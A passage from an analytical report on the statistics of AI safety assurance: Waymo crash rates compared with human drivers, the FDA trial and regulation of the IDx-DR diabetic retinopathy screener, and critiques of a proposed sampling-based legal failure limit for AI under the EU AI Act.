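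Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the same areas. They use benchmarks for surface streets because crash rates on motorways differ. They count Waymo's own crashes from the reports the company must file with NHTSA. They also adjust for the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive most, and for injury crashes not reported to the police.

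Readers may distrust the last adjustment because it raises the human crash rate and Waymo's staff do the analysis. But the company publishes its crash data, so outsiders can redo the calculation with other assumptions. If the benchmark for injury crashes were 50% too high, human drivers would have had about 684 crashes instead of 1,026, and the reduction would still be 73%. The adjustment matters less for serious crashes because the police nearly always record them.

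The choice of drivers to compare with could matter more. If careful, sober drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's reduction relative to them is 64% rather than 82%. Waymo's cars are also newer than most cars on the road, so some of the benefit may come from good brakes and tyres. None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the result for injuries. The first two would both have to be true in an extreme form to come close.

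A better reason for caution is that the averages combine cities with very different amounts of driving. Up to March 2026, Waymo had driven 80.6 million miles in Phoenix and 5.4 million in Atlanta. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) made no benchmark comparison for Atlanta or Mountain View because it had driven too few miles there. At the average benchmark rate, human drivers would have about one serious crash in 5.4 million miles, so having no serious crashes in Atlanta would be weak evidence about the risk of serious injury there.

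### Too few miles for deaths

At the US rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 270 million miles would lead to about three deaths. That is too few to show a large improvement, even if Waymo had none:

| Deaths in 270 million miles | Upper limit on deaths per 100 million miles, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 |
| One | 1.8 |
| Two | 2.3 |
| Three | 2.9 |

At least two people had died by the end of 2025 in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then hit him. Waymo's software does not appear to have caused either crash, but the benchmarks for human drivers include deaths like these, so a fair comparison has to count them for Waymo too.

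With two deaths, the upper limit is 2.3, almost twice the US rate of 1.2. A benchmark for involvement in deaths should be somewhat higher than the US rate, because a death in a two-car collision counts once in the national figure but would count against both cars here. Even a benchmark 50% higher, at 1.8, would be below the upper limit. Waymo's data therefore do not yet support a claim that its cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers.

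Waymo's 270 million miles are enough to show with 95% confidence that its cars are involved in less than one death per million hours. At 25 mph, those miles take 10.8 million hours, and with two deaths the upper limit is 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Human drivers also meet the one-in-a-million standard, with about 0.3 deaths per million hours at the same speed. The miles are too few to demonstrate the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death.

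Waymo's cars probably prevent deaths, since the injury data show 95% fewer serious crashes than for human drivers. But deaths would fall by the same 95% only if the same share of serious crashes were fatal for Waymo as for human drivers, and about three serious crashes are too few to check this. If Waymo had no further deaths, its record would support an upper limit of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles after a total of about 525 million miles, which it would reach in late 2027 at its 2026 pace.

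### Two crashes with one truck

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo found that its software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because it pointed in a different direction from the tow truck. The company updated the fleet over the following weeks and, in February 2024, formally recalled the old software on 444 vehicles.

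This was a systematic failure, since no part had broken and both cars ran the same program. Any other Waymo that came up behind the tow truck that day could have hit the pickup too. Two human drivers might also have hit it, but one driver's misjudgement would not have made the next driver's more likely.

Robotaxi accidents may come in clusters, as with trains that share a network, for instance when a parade, flood or power cut puts many cars in the same unfamiliar situation. The confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, but two crashes with the same truck are closer to a single event. A short record can therefore make the crash rate look lower and more certain than it is.

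### New software and new cities

The update that fixed the towing problem also created a new program, so strictly the count of failure-free miles should restart from zero, as it does for any repaired software. If Waymo released new driving software every month and its cars drove 50 million miles a quarter, each version would drive about 16.5 million miles. If nobody died in that time, the upper limit on the fatality rate, calculated from that version's miles alone, would be 18 deaths per 100 million miles, 15 times the human rate.

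Ignoring all earlier miles is too pessimistic, because most updates change only part of the software and developers test them before release. But treating 270 million miles driven on many software versions as evidence about the latest one assumes that no update made driving more dangerous. Conservative Bayesian inference could count the earlier miles as partial evidence if an assessor could justify an estimate of the probability of a bad update. The operator's update history would be the natural evidence for that estimate.

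Regulators have taken some steps to make this easier. The EU regulation requires the car to record which software version was running at each collision or emergency manoeuvre, so investigators can count events by version. Sandhu and colleagues note that the UN rules assume the software does not learn while driving in a way that changes its behaviour. If it did, cars that started with the same version could gradually come to behave differently.

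Moving to a new place changes the operational profile even if the software stays the same. In July 2026 Waymo announced plans for driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Denver has snow every winter, but the 80 million miles driven in Phoenix include very little. The company was also starting to test its system on a new vehicle, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with a specialist on board. A different body and different sensor positions can change the network's input, so the old record is weaker evidence for the new car. A staged rollout, first with a human on board, then carrying only employees, then the public, limits the harm from unexpected problems but doesn't produce enough miles to measure rare crashes.

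### Simulating rare crashes

Developers can run a new software version through millions of simulated miles overnight. The JRC describes two methods. One replays recordings of entire past trips with the new software to estimate the crashes it would have had, but the people in a recording cannot react if the software brakes earlier or takes a different path. The other generates traffic situations with varied details and weights each by how often it occurs on real roads.

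Ordinary random sampling wastes most simulation runs, because nearly all situations are harmless. Importance sampling deliberately generates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then corrects for this by weighting each crash. The weight is the real probability of the crash's conditions divided by their probability in the simulation. The estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

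In an invented example, a car encounters pedestrians who step out from behind a van. The road is wet in 1 encounter in 100, and the pedestrian appears very late in 1 in 1,000, independently of the weather. The car hits the pedestrian only when both happen, and then one time in ten. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.1, or one crash in a million encounters.

If the simulation now makes the road wet in half of the encounters and the pedestrian late in half, again independently, then about 2,500 of 10,000 runs have both conditions and about 250 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of (0.01 ÷ 0.5) × (0.001 ÷ 0.5), or 4 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate is 250 × 4 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 10,000 = 10⁻⁶ per encounter, which matches the true rate. Its random error is about 6%. Ordinary sampling would need 250 million runs to produce as many crashes, 25,000 times more.

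The method estimates the crash rate in the simulation, which can differ from the rate on real roads. If people run when it rains, and so appear late five times as often on wet roads, the true rate is five crashes in a million encounters, but the calculation still gives one. If instead a low sun blinds the cameras in one encounter in 100,000, and the car hits the pedestrian every time, the true rate is 11 in a million, and a simulator that doesn't model glare misses ten of those 11 crashes. More runs reduce only the random error, which was already the smallest source of error.

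Engineers at Sizewell B faced the same difficulty when they assigned probabilities to accidents that had never happened. There is much more data on road traffic than on reactor accidents, but the JRC warns that crash records are hard to match to the conditions in which a particular robotaxi will drive, and that data on the most severe crashes are scarce. It says the results depend on an accurate and sufficiently complete description of both the traffic situations and the system's weaknesses, and recommends combining them with qualitative arguments. Developers can check that description mainly against real driving, by comparing the simulator's predictions with the fleet's record of minor collisions and hard braking, which are common enough to count. Good agreement makes the simulator's predictions about deaths more credible, but it would not have led a developer to simulate a backwards pickup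 truck before December 2023.

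## Eye screening without a doctor: medical AI judged against people

Medical regulators also compare AI with people, and they accept error rates too high for even the loosest SIL. IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore) checks eye photographs for damage from diabetes. In 2018 it became the first AI the US regulator, the FDA, authorised to diagnose without a clinician reading the images. In the trial behind that decision, it gave the wrong result for 90 of 819 patients, or 11%. That is about 110,000 times a limit of one error per million patients.

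### The trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. More than 24,000 people a year lose vision to it in the United States, although early treatment can prevent much of the harm. To screen for it with IDx-DR, a staff member at a primary care clinic takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks the image quality, and another looks for signs such as small haemorrhages and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. Patients who test positive should see an eye specialist, and the rest should come back later for another test.

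*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten clinics. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but a contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

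For the reference standard, expert photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, plus a scan that measures retinal thickness. Three experienced graders at a reading centre in Wisconsin assessed the photographs without seeing IDx-DR's results, and the majority decided.

| Measure | Patients | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | Target | Value to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
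| Sensitivity: share of patients with the disease that the system detects | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% | 75% |
| Specificity: share of patients without it that the system clears | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

The estimates include statistical adjustments, so they differ slightly from the raw counts. The system produced a result for 96.1% of the patients the reading centre graded.

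The last two columns are easy to confuse. IDx and the FDA agreed on the targets in advance, and both estimates exceed them. But to succeed, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the trial did not show with that confidence that the system detects at least 85% of cases.

The graders judged from the photographs that one of the 25 patients the system missed had a sight-threatening form of the disease, swelling near the centre of the retina, and that the other 24 had less serious forms. The system detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form, in which abnormal new blood vessels grow. This is reassuring, but with only 16 such patients, the miss rate for this form could still be as high as 17%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

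### Why the FDA accepted the errors

A miss rate of 12.6% per patient with the disease, treated as a probability of failure on demand, is outside the SIL 1 band, which ends at 10%. But if a safety system misses a person in front of a press, that person may die within a second, while retinopathy usually takes years to destroy someone's sight.

Screening by eye doctors also missed many cases. About half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year, according to Malvina Eydelman, an FDA official quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*. Those who do may not get a correct diagnosis. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, by the same grading scale.

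If 1,000 people have undetected disease and half of them see an ophthalmologist who detects 73% of cases, 365 get a diagnosis. If all 1,000 take the AI test at their usual clinic, it detects 872. Even if only half of these then go to the specialist, 436 people reach treatment, which is still more than 365. These calculations combine results from different studies, so they are only a rough guide to the benefit.

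In its decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, the FDA identified missed disease as the main risk and gave two reasons why it is tolerable. The disease progresses slowly, so later screenings offer more chances to detect it, and patients should see an eye specialist every year anyway. The FDA thought a false alarm did little harm because it sends the patient to an examination they should have had already.

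The second reason is weak for the people the device is meant to help, because they skip their annual examinations. The first also needs qualifying, because testing the same eye again next week will probably repeat a miss. In a separate study, operators tested 24 people ten times each, and for 23 of them every usable set of photographs produced the same result. Misses are therefore systematic, and a patient with the disease, who has a 12.6% chance of being missed once, probably has a higher chance of being missed twice than the 1.6% expected if the tests were independent. Next year's test helps mainly because the disease may have become worse and easier to see.

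### For and against a human benchmark

A relative standard measures whether patients are better off with the device, which is what matters most to them. A limit of one miss in a million would have kept IDx-DR off the market and left many people with no test. A relative standard is also practical to check. The trial needed about 200 patients with the disease, whereas showing a miss rate below one in a million would take three million such patients without a miss. At the trial's rate of disease, testers would have to screen about 12 million people to find that many.

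It is difficult to decide which clinicians to use as the benchmark, much as robotaxi regulators must choose between average and careful drivers. A device that missed half of all cases would do better than the ophthalmologists in two of the three studies and much worse than those in the third. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, leaves the choice open. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the agency suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a qualified panel or with "a median clinician in practice". The panel is the stricter test, because an ordinary clinician will sometimes disagree with it.

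The right benchmark also depends on what the device replaces. A device with 87% sensitivity could make care worse in a region where trained graders already screen nearly everyone, but it would improve care where half the patients go unexamined.

A more serious objection is that equal averages can hide very different errors. Doctors have different blind spots, so one may detect disease that another missed, but every copy of IDx-DR has the same blind spots. If 5% of patients with the disease belong to a group in which the system detects only half of cases, and it detects 89.2% of cases in everyone else, its overall sensitivity is still 87.2%. A trial with 198 cases would include about ten from that group, and detecting five of those ten would give a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81% for the group's sensitivity.

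Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race, sex or age on sensitivity, but the trial was too small to rule one out. The 819 patients included only 12 Asian people, perhaps three of whom had the disease. The trial also had no usable result for 13% of Black participants, compared with 6% of white participants. The paper reports no significant difference by race in these missing results, but a gap this large between groups of these sizes would arise by chance in only about 1 in 1,000 trials. Some of these people lacked a reference grading, so the system did not cause every missing result. The trial still provides less evidence about how well the system works for Black patients than the number enrolled suggests.

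A better remedy than a one-in-a-million limit, which would also be an average, is to set a minimum sensitivity for each important group and recruit enough patients from each to check it.

### When the experts disagree

The correct answer in eye screening is set by expert opinion, and experts disagree. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* found that individual readers in one urban screening programme rejected from 3% to 27% of images as too poor to grade. An AI's measured sensitivity also depends on the grading criteria. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, describes a Dutch study in which three retinal specialists graded patients' photographs by two sets of criteria. The AI system IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% by one set and 68% by the other.

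Disagreement between graders limits how low a failure rate a test can measure. Suppose that two graders disagree about one patient in 100, and that each is equally likely to be wrong. In a test on a million patients, they would disagree about 10,000, and each grader's labels would be wrong for about 5,000. Judged against one grader's labels, a perfect system would therefore appear to make 5,000 errors, and a system that fails once in a million patients would appear to make 5,001.

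Subtracting the 5,000 does not work because the number of wrong labels varies by chance, typically by about 70 either way. Even a system with 100 real failures, a hundred times the limit, would be hard to tell from a perfect one. Distinguishing failures at the limit from this variation would take about 13 billion patients, more than everyone alive, and testers would need to know the rate of wrong labels almost exactly.

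Using more graders per patient can reduce wrong labels if the graders' mistakes are independent. The table gives the expected number of wrong labels per million patients when the majority decides. The last column also assumes that one patient in 1,000 has photographs that every grader misreads.

| Graders per patient | Wrong labels, independent mistakes | Wrong labels, with some misleading photographs |
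|---|---|---|
| One | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Three | 75 | 1,075 |
| Five | 1.2 | 1,001 |
| Seven | 0.02 | 1,000 |

Seven independent graders would be enough. At a minute per patient they would need 58 person-years, which is expensive but possible. But the last column is more realistic, because different graders find the same images hard, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did with inputs. In the IDx-DR trial, for example, the retinal scan revealed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, but the reading centre had identified it from the photographs in only six. The other 13 are 1.6% of the patients analysed, 16 times the proportion assumed in the table. More graders looking at the same photographs might well have missed the swelling too.

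A system can even score higher because of errors in the labels if it makes the same errors. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, where the graders worked from the same flat photographs as the software. Sensitivity fell to 87% in the trial, and Abràmoff and colleagues give the better reference standard as one likely reason. The less experienced photographers and more representative patients probably contributed too.

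Testers could leave out the disputed patients and count failures among the other 990,000, but the result would not cover borderline cases, where errors are most likely. They could instead count only misses that lead to sight loss, the outcome that ultimately matters, but this takes years of follow-up. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that most studies of AI for retinal images still measure diagnostic accuracy rather than what happens to patients.

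Label error matters much less for a relative standard with a target of 85% than for a target of 99.9999%. A few wrong labels in 198 move the result by a percentage point or two, which is enough to determine whether a system meets the stricter target.

### Thresholds and monitoring since 2018

The FDA has not made IDx-DR's targets a general rule. Its regulation for this type of device requires trials to report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, but sets no minimum for either. It also bars developers from treating several samples from one patient as independent without good reason, since they may be correlated, like successive images of an airport sign. A rival product had to exceed 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, according to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, a Danish study, found no universally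 accepted threshold.

IDx-DR also has a European CE mark. EU device law requires manufacturers to weigh benefits against risks and to monitor their products in use, but it sets no minimum accuracy. The EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, also without specifying a number.

Software updates are checked less strictly than they would be in a nuclear plant. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* shows that the manufacturer compared a later version with the original on data from the first trial, where their sensitivities were 87.69% and 87.37%. This is a reasonable check for obvious harm, but each reuse of a test set makes it easier to fit the software to those particular patients. Final FDA guidance issued in August 2025 sets out how manufacturers of AI devices can have a plan for future changes authorised in advance. If they follow the plan exactly, they do not need a new submission for each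 update, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

The system's reliability is hard to measure in routine use. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician also removes a source of feedback. A specialist examines the patients the system refers, so clinics can count false alarms, but nobody routinely examines the patients it clears. In the trial, 25 of the 581 patients the system cleared had the disease, or about one in 23, and outside a trial most of them would have gone home with the error unnoticed. To measure misses, someone has to re-examine a sample of clear results.

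The FDA knows it has little evidence about how devices perform in use. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on the subject, saying that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device behaves in a changing clinical environment, according to Medical Device Network (2025). The agency had still not finalized its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life by October 2026, when it made the guidance a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

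The FDA's 2026 discussion paper, which is not guidance and does not commit the agency to anything, considers a larger change for generative AI, which produces open-ended text or images. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency's concern that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for representative testing to be practical. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the proposed methods as repeated benchmark tests, checks for drift and reviews of sampled outputs by independent clinicians. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this approach because a trial examines only one version on one group of patients.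 Trials do have that limit, but monitoring finds a dangerous error only after patients have been exposed to it, and only if the sample includes enough of the people it affects.

In December 2026, ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use (ECRI, 2026). *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027 and analyse more than 12 months of data. It puts the number of authorised AI devices at over 1,600.

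## An emergency brake certificate: proposals for a legal failure limit

The EU AI Act requires developers to reduce the risks of high-risk AI systems to an acceptable level, but it sets no maximum failure rate. Levy and Perl (2026) propose in *Bounding the Black Box* that a public authority set one and that developers show by sampling that their systems meet it. Their example is a car's emergency brake, limited to one failure in a billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour), a figure taken from aviation. Setting the limit before testing is a good idea, but the test they recommend cannot demonstrate a rate anywhere near that low.

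### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I lists product laws, and AI that serves as a safety component of a product covered by those laws can be high-risk.

Article 9 requires developers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and to reduce them through design "in as far as technically feasible". The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, gives no scale for that judgement. Developers must also test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. They therefore need a numerical limit before testing starts, but can choose its value and unit, and both one missed pedestrian in 100 and one in a million are probabilistic thresholds.

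Article 15 calls for an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions for use, and the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) use machine-learning research to examine how hard these duties will be to apply, and hope to inform the standards that are meant to fill in the details.

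A developer who follows a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request and accepted by it, can presume that the system complies with the matching part of the Act. These standards are late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites the delay as one reason why compliance has been harder than expected. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Even the finished standards are unlikely to contain a failure rate, because the Commission asked for general standards rather than one for each use, and a tolerable error rate for a hiring tool has little bearing on one for a surgical robot.

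An emergency brake in a car mostly falls outside these duties. Cars are in Section B of Annex I, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in that section, not including Articles 9 and 15. The Commission has to take the requirements of those two articles into account when it writes new vehicle rules, but for now a carmaker's obligations come from vehicle law. Levy and Perl's certificate would have to be added to that law, or they would need to use a different product as their example.

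### How much risk reduction is enough?

The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act told developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because a developer can always add one more precaution. They pointed to medical devices, where the Commission had objected in 2010 to a standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of precautions. The revised standard required manufacturers to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew how much risk reduction was enough, and some consultants advised manufacturers to put their economic analysis in a separate document.

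The European Parliament wanted risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final Act omits "reasonably", but it replaces "as far as possible" with the Parliament's "technically feasible". The Act also limits Article 9 to risks that developers can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information.

The main dispute is whether developers may consider cost when deciding which precautions to take. If a second sensor added €200 to the price of each car and prevented one death per million cars sold, it would cost €200 million per death prevented. Under a literal reading of Article 9, the sensor would be required because it is technically feasible. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, interprets the article as requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", the principle HSE applies to tolerable risks. Under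 that principle, a developer can stop adding precautions when the next one would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth, so it could probably leave the sensor out.

Teichmann's reading seems more workable, and the text of Article 9 gives it some support by limiting which risks the article covers. But neither reading produces a failure rate. Both make the acceptable risk depend on the technology available, and Teichmann expects that risk to shrink as methods improve. A fixed limit, by contrast, could keep a system off the market even if nobody knows how to build a better one, or allow a system that is worse than its competitors.

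### Numbers in existing AI laws

Levy and Perl looked for a measurable definition of acceptable risk in the EU AI Act, Chinese regulations, the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and the Council of Europe's AI convention. They found none and conclude that no major framework has one. Their survey does not cover every pending bill.

The EU Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but this threshold measures the size of the training run, not how often the model fails. The closest thing to a failure limit in EU law is probably the footnote on driverless vehicles, which gives an optional figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

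### A limit first, then a test

In the first stage of Levy and Perl's scheme, an authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and defines the inputs to which that limit applies. They compare it to a speed limit, which implies that society accepts the accidents that still happen below it. Engineers cannot derive such a number from the system, so Levy and Perl want public deliberation about it before anyone runs a test.

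In the second stage, the developer samples the system's behaviour and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the limit. An outside body could repeat the test without seeing the network's weights, and the developer would have to repeat it after any material update. Developers can now satisfy many requirements by documenting their procedures, whereas this certificate would contain a claim about the product itself that others could refute.

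For the emergency brake, Levy and Perl divide the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour among conditions that could make the network miss a pedestrian. They name glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise in the sensor. Each condition gets its own limit, weighted by how often it occurs. They give no figures for the individual conditions, so the ones below are invented:

| Condition | Share of driving hours | Allowed failures per hour in that condition | Contribution to the total per hour |
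|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The contributions add up to 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept, but they report no measurements from any braking network. They list a trial on a deployed system among their priorities for future work.

### How the sampling method works

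The second stage relies on two existing tools. One, described in *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021), estimates how often small random changes to an image would make a network misclassify it. The tester makes about 1,000 copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. A copy counts as a failure if that confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 60%.

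RoMA fits a normal distribution to the confidence scores and calculates how much of the curve lies above the threshold, rather than counting failures, which may be too rare to appear among 1,000 copies. In one example the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated probability of failure was about 4% per altered image.

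This requires the scores to follow a normal distribution, which they usually do not. In an experiment on 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, the scores were normally distributed for fewer than 13% of the images. When the scores are not normally distributed, RoMA applies a Box-Cox transformation, which rescales them to bring their distribution closer to normal, and checks again. If the rescaled scores also fail the check, RoMA gives no result. It gave a result for about 90% of the photographs, with average failure probabilities from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats.

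The second tool, gRoMA, extends the estimate from single images to a whole category, such as pedestrians. It runs RoMA on a sample of images from the category and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, the general bound Pai used for the airport sign detector, to limit the error of the average. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tried it on 100 images from each of ten categories and reported robustness scores between 99.52% and 99.91%.

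Those scores leave out the network's ordinary mistakes, because gRoMA uses only images that the network classifies correctly before anyone adds noise. The network in this experiment was 93.7% accurate, so it misclassified about one unaltered test image in 16. Levy and Perl apply the same rule to the emergency brake, so a network that missed one pedestrian in 16 in clear, unaltered images could still get an excellent score.

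The margin of error is also far too wide for a strict limit. The gRoMA researchers set it at five percentage points, so a score of 99.91% supports only the claim that the failure rate per altered image is below about 5.1%, which is about 51,000 times a limit of one in a million.

Even the five-point margin depends on limits that some scores could fall outside. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that every score is certain to lie between, but the researchers used five standard deviations either side of the average. The only certain limits are 0 and 1. With those, the inequality guarantees only that the chance of overstating robustness by more than five points is below 61%. The researchers would need about 920 images per category, instead of 100, to guarantee a chance below 1%.

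### Estimating the tail of the curve

A failure probability of one in a million puts the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the mean score, and one in a billion puts it at 6.0. The highest of 1,000 scores is usually a little over three standard deviations above the mean. The estimate therefore depends on scores following a normal curve far beyond the data, as in Braband and Schäbe's railway example.

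Small errors matter a great deal that far into the curve's tail. If the true standard deviation is 5% larger than the estimate, which is quite possible with 1,000 scores, a calculated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ should be about 5.5 × 10⁻⁹. An error in the shape of the curve can be much worse. If one noise pattern in 100,000 makes the network fail for an unrelated reason, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 copies include no such pattern, and the scores could look normal. RoMA might then give a probability of 10⁻⁹ when the true probability was 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times higher.

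Levy and Perl cite a validation study in *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) as evidence that RoMA is accurate enough for safety-critical uses. The study compared RoMA with an exact method on six small artificial networks. The exact failure rates were between 10.6% and 95.4%, and RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of them. RoMA underestimated the failure rate of the most reliable network, giving 9.6% instead of 10.6%. An error of one percentage point is small when the rate is 10%, but it is 10,000 times a limit of one in a million.

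The study also tested RoMA on a language model that classified sentences as positive or negative, using sentences with added typing errors. The scores did not follow a normal distribution even after the transformation, but RoMA still estimated robustness at 94.44%, against 94.61% when the researchers tried every possible error. Levy and Perl find this encouraging, though they accept that RoMA offers no formal guarantee in such cases. The result is little evidence that RoMA can estimate rare failures, because more than 5% of inputs failed here, and an ordinary sample would contain many failures at that rate.

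### Trillions of samples

Hoeffding's inequality would be impractical for very low failure rates even if every score were exact. For an upper bound at 99% confidence with a margin of *t*, the formula Pai used becomes

*n* = ln(100) / (2*t*²).

The failure-free test needs only about ln(100)/*t* trials. With the margin *t* equal to the limit itself, the difference is enormous:

| Limit, failures per trial | Failure-free trials, 99% confidence | Samples by Hoeffding's inequality, 99% confidence |
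|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

At ten samples a second, the failure-free test for a failure limit of one in a million takes a little over five days, while the Hoeffding test takes about 7,300 years. For a limit of one in a billion, the Hoeffding test takes over seven billion years.

Hoeffding's inequality requires so many samples because it allows for results that vary as widely as possible, as they would if half the trials failed. The failure-free test needs fewer because results hardly vary when failures are rare. Levy and Perl suggest using the inequality to calculate the sample size for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they don't give the result. They acknowledge that its bounds are very conservative and could lead developers to abandon safe models. Replacing the inequality with the binomial formula would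 solve this particular problem.

### From altered images to hours of driving

The brake's failure limit is per hour, while gRoMA produces a probability per altered image. Converting one into the other requires knowing how often the car has to brake for a pedestrian and how many images the network has to get wrong before it brakes too late, and Levy and Perl supply neither figure.

The first can change the target. If a car has to make an emergency stop for a pedestrian once in 1,000 hours, the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour allows the brake to miss one pedestrian in a million. A tester could demonstrate this with 4.6 million realistic encounters and no misses. If such stops are ten times rarer, the brake may miss one pedestrian in 100,000. A limit on missed pedestrians also does not prevent the brake from stopping the car on a motorway when nobody is there, so false stops need their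 own limit.

Adding noise to known images can reveal that a network is fragile, but it doesn't reproduce the operational profile. In the published experiments, the noise changed each pixel by at most 4% of its range. Scratches and glare can cause much larger changes, turning part of an image black or white. RoMA lets a tester draw the alterations from any distribution, so a developer could simulate realistic glare, but every test image would still start from a photograph of a pedestrian whom the network had already recognised. Someone in an unusual costume, or half hidden behind a van, may look unlike any of those photographs.

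### Levy and Perl's replies

Levy and Perl discuss several of these weaknesses. They say that random sampling could miss a "narrow but catastrophic vulnerability manifold", a small region of inputs where the network fails badly, and so certify an unsafe system. They also warn that a badly chosen set of inputs would certify the wrong thing. The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the chosen set.

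For inputs outside the set, they suggest a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions and makes the car perform a safe manoeuvre. This could help in a snowstorm but, as with factory cameras, it probably wouldn't help when the image looks ordinary.

If the scores do not follow a normal distribution, Levy and Perl offer two alternatives. The developer can test every possible input, which is feasible only for very small problems, or narrow the set of inputs until the scores are normally distributed. Narrowing the set is risky because the developer would be choosing conditions in which the method works, and pedestrians would still appear in the excluded conditions. Levy and Perl would require the developer to state which conditions the certificate excludes, and they accept that high-risk uses may need full coverage.

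They also welcome a cycle in which developers retrain a network that fails the test and try again. Littlewood and Wright's warning about repeated tests applies here. A network exactly at the limit has a 1% chance of passing a test at 99% confidence. If the developer submits 50 retrained versions that are no better, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. An authority would have to count the failed attempts or require stronger evidence after each one.

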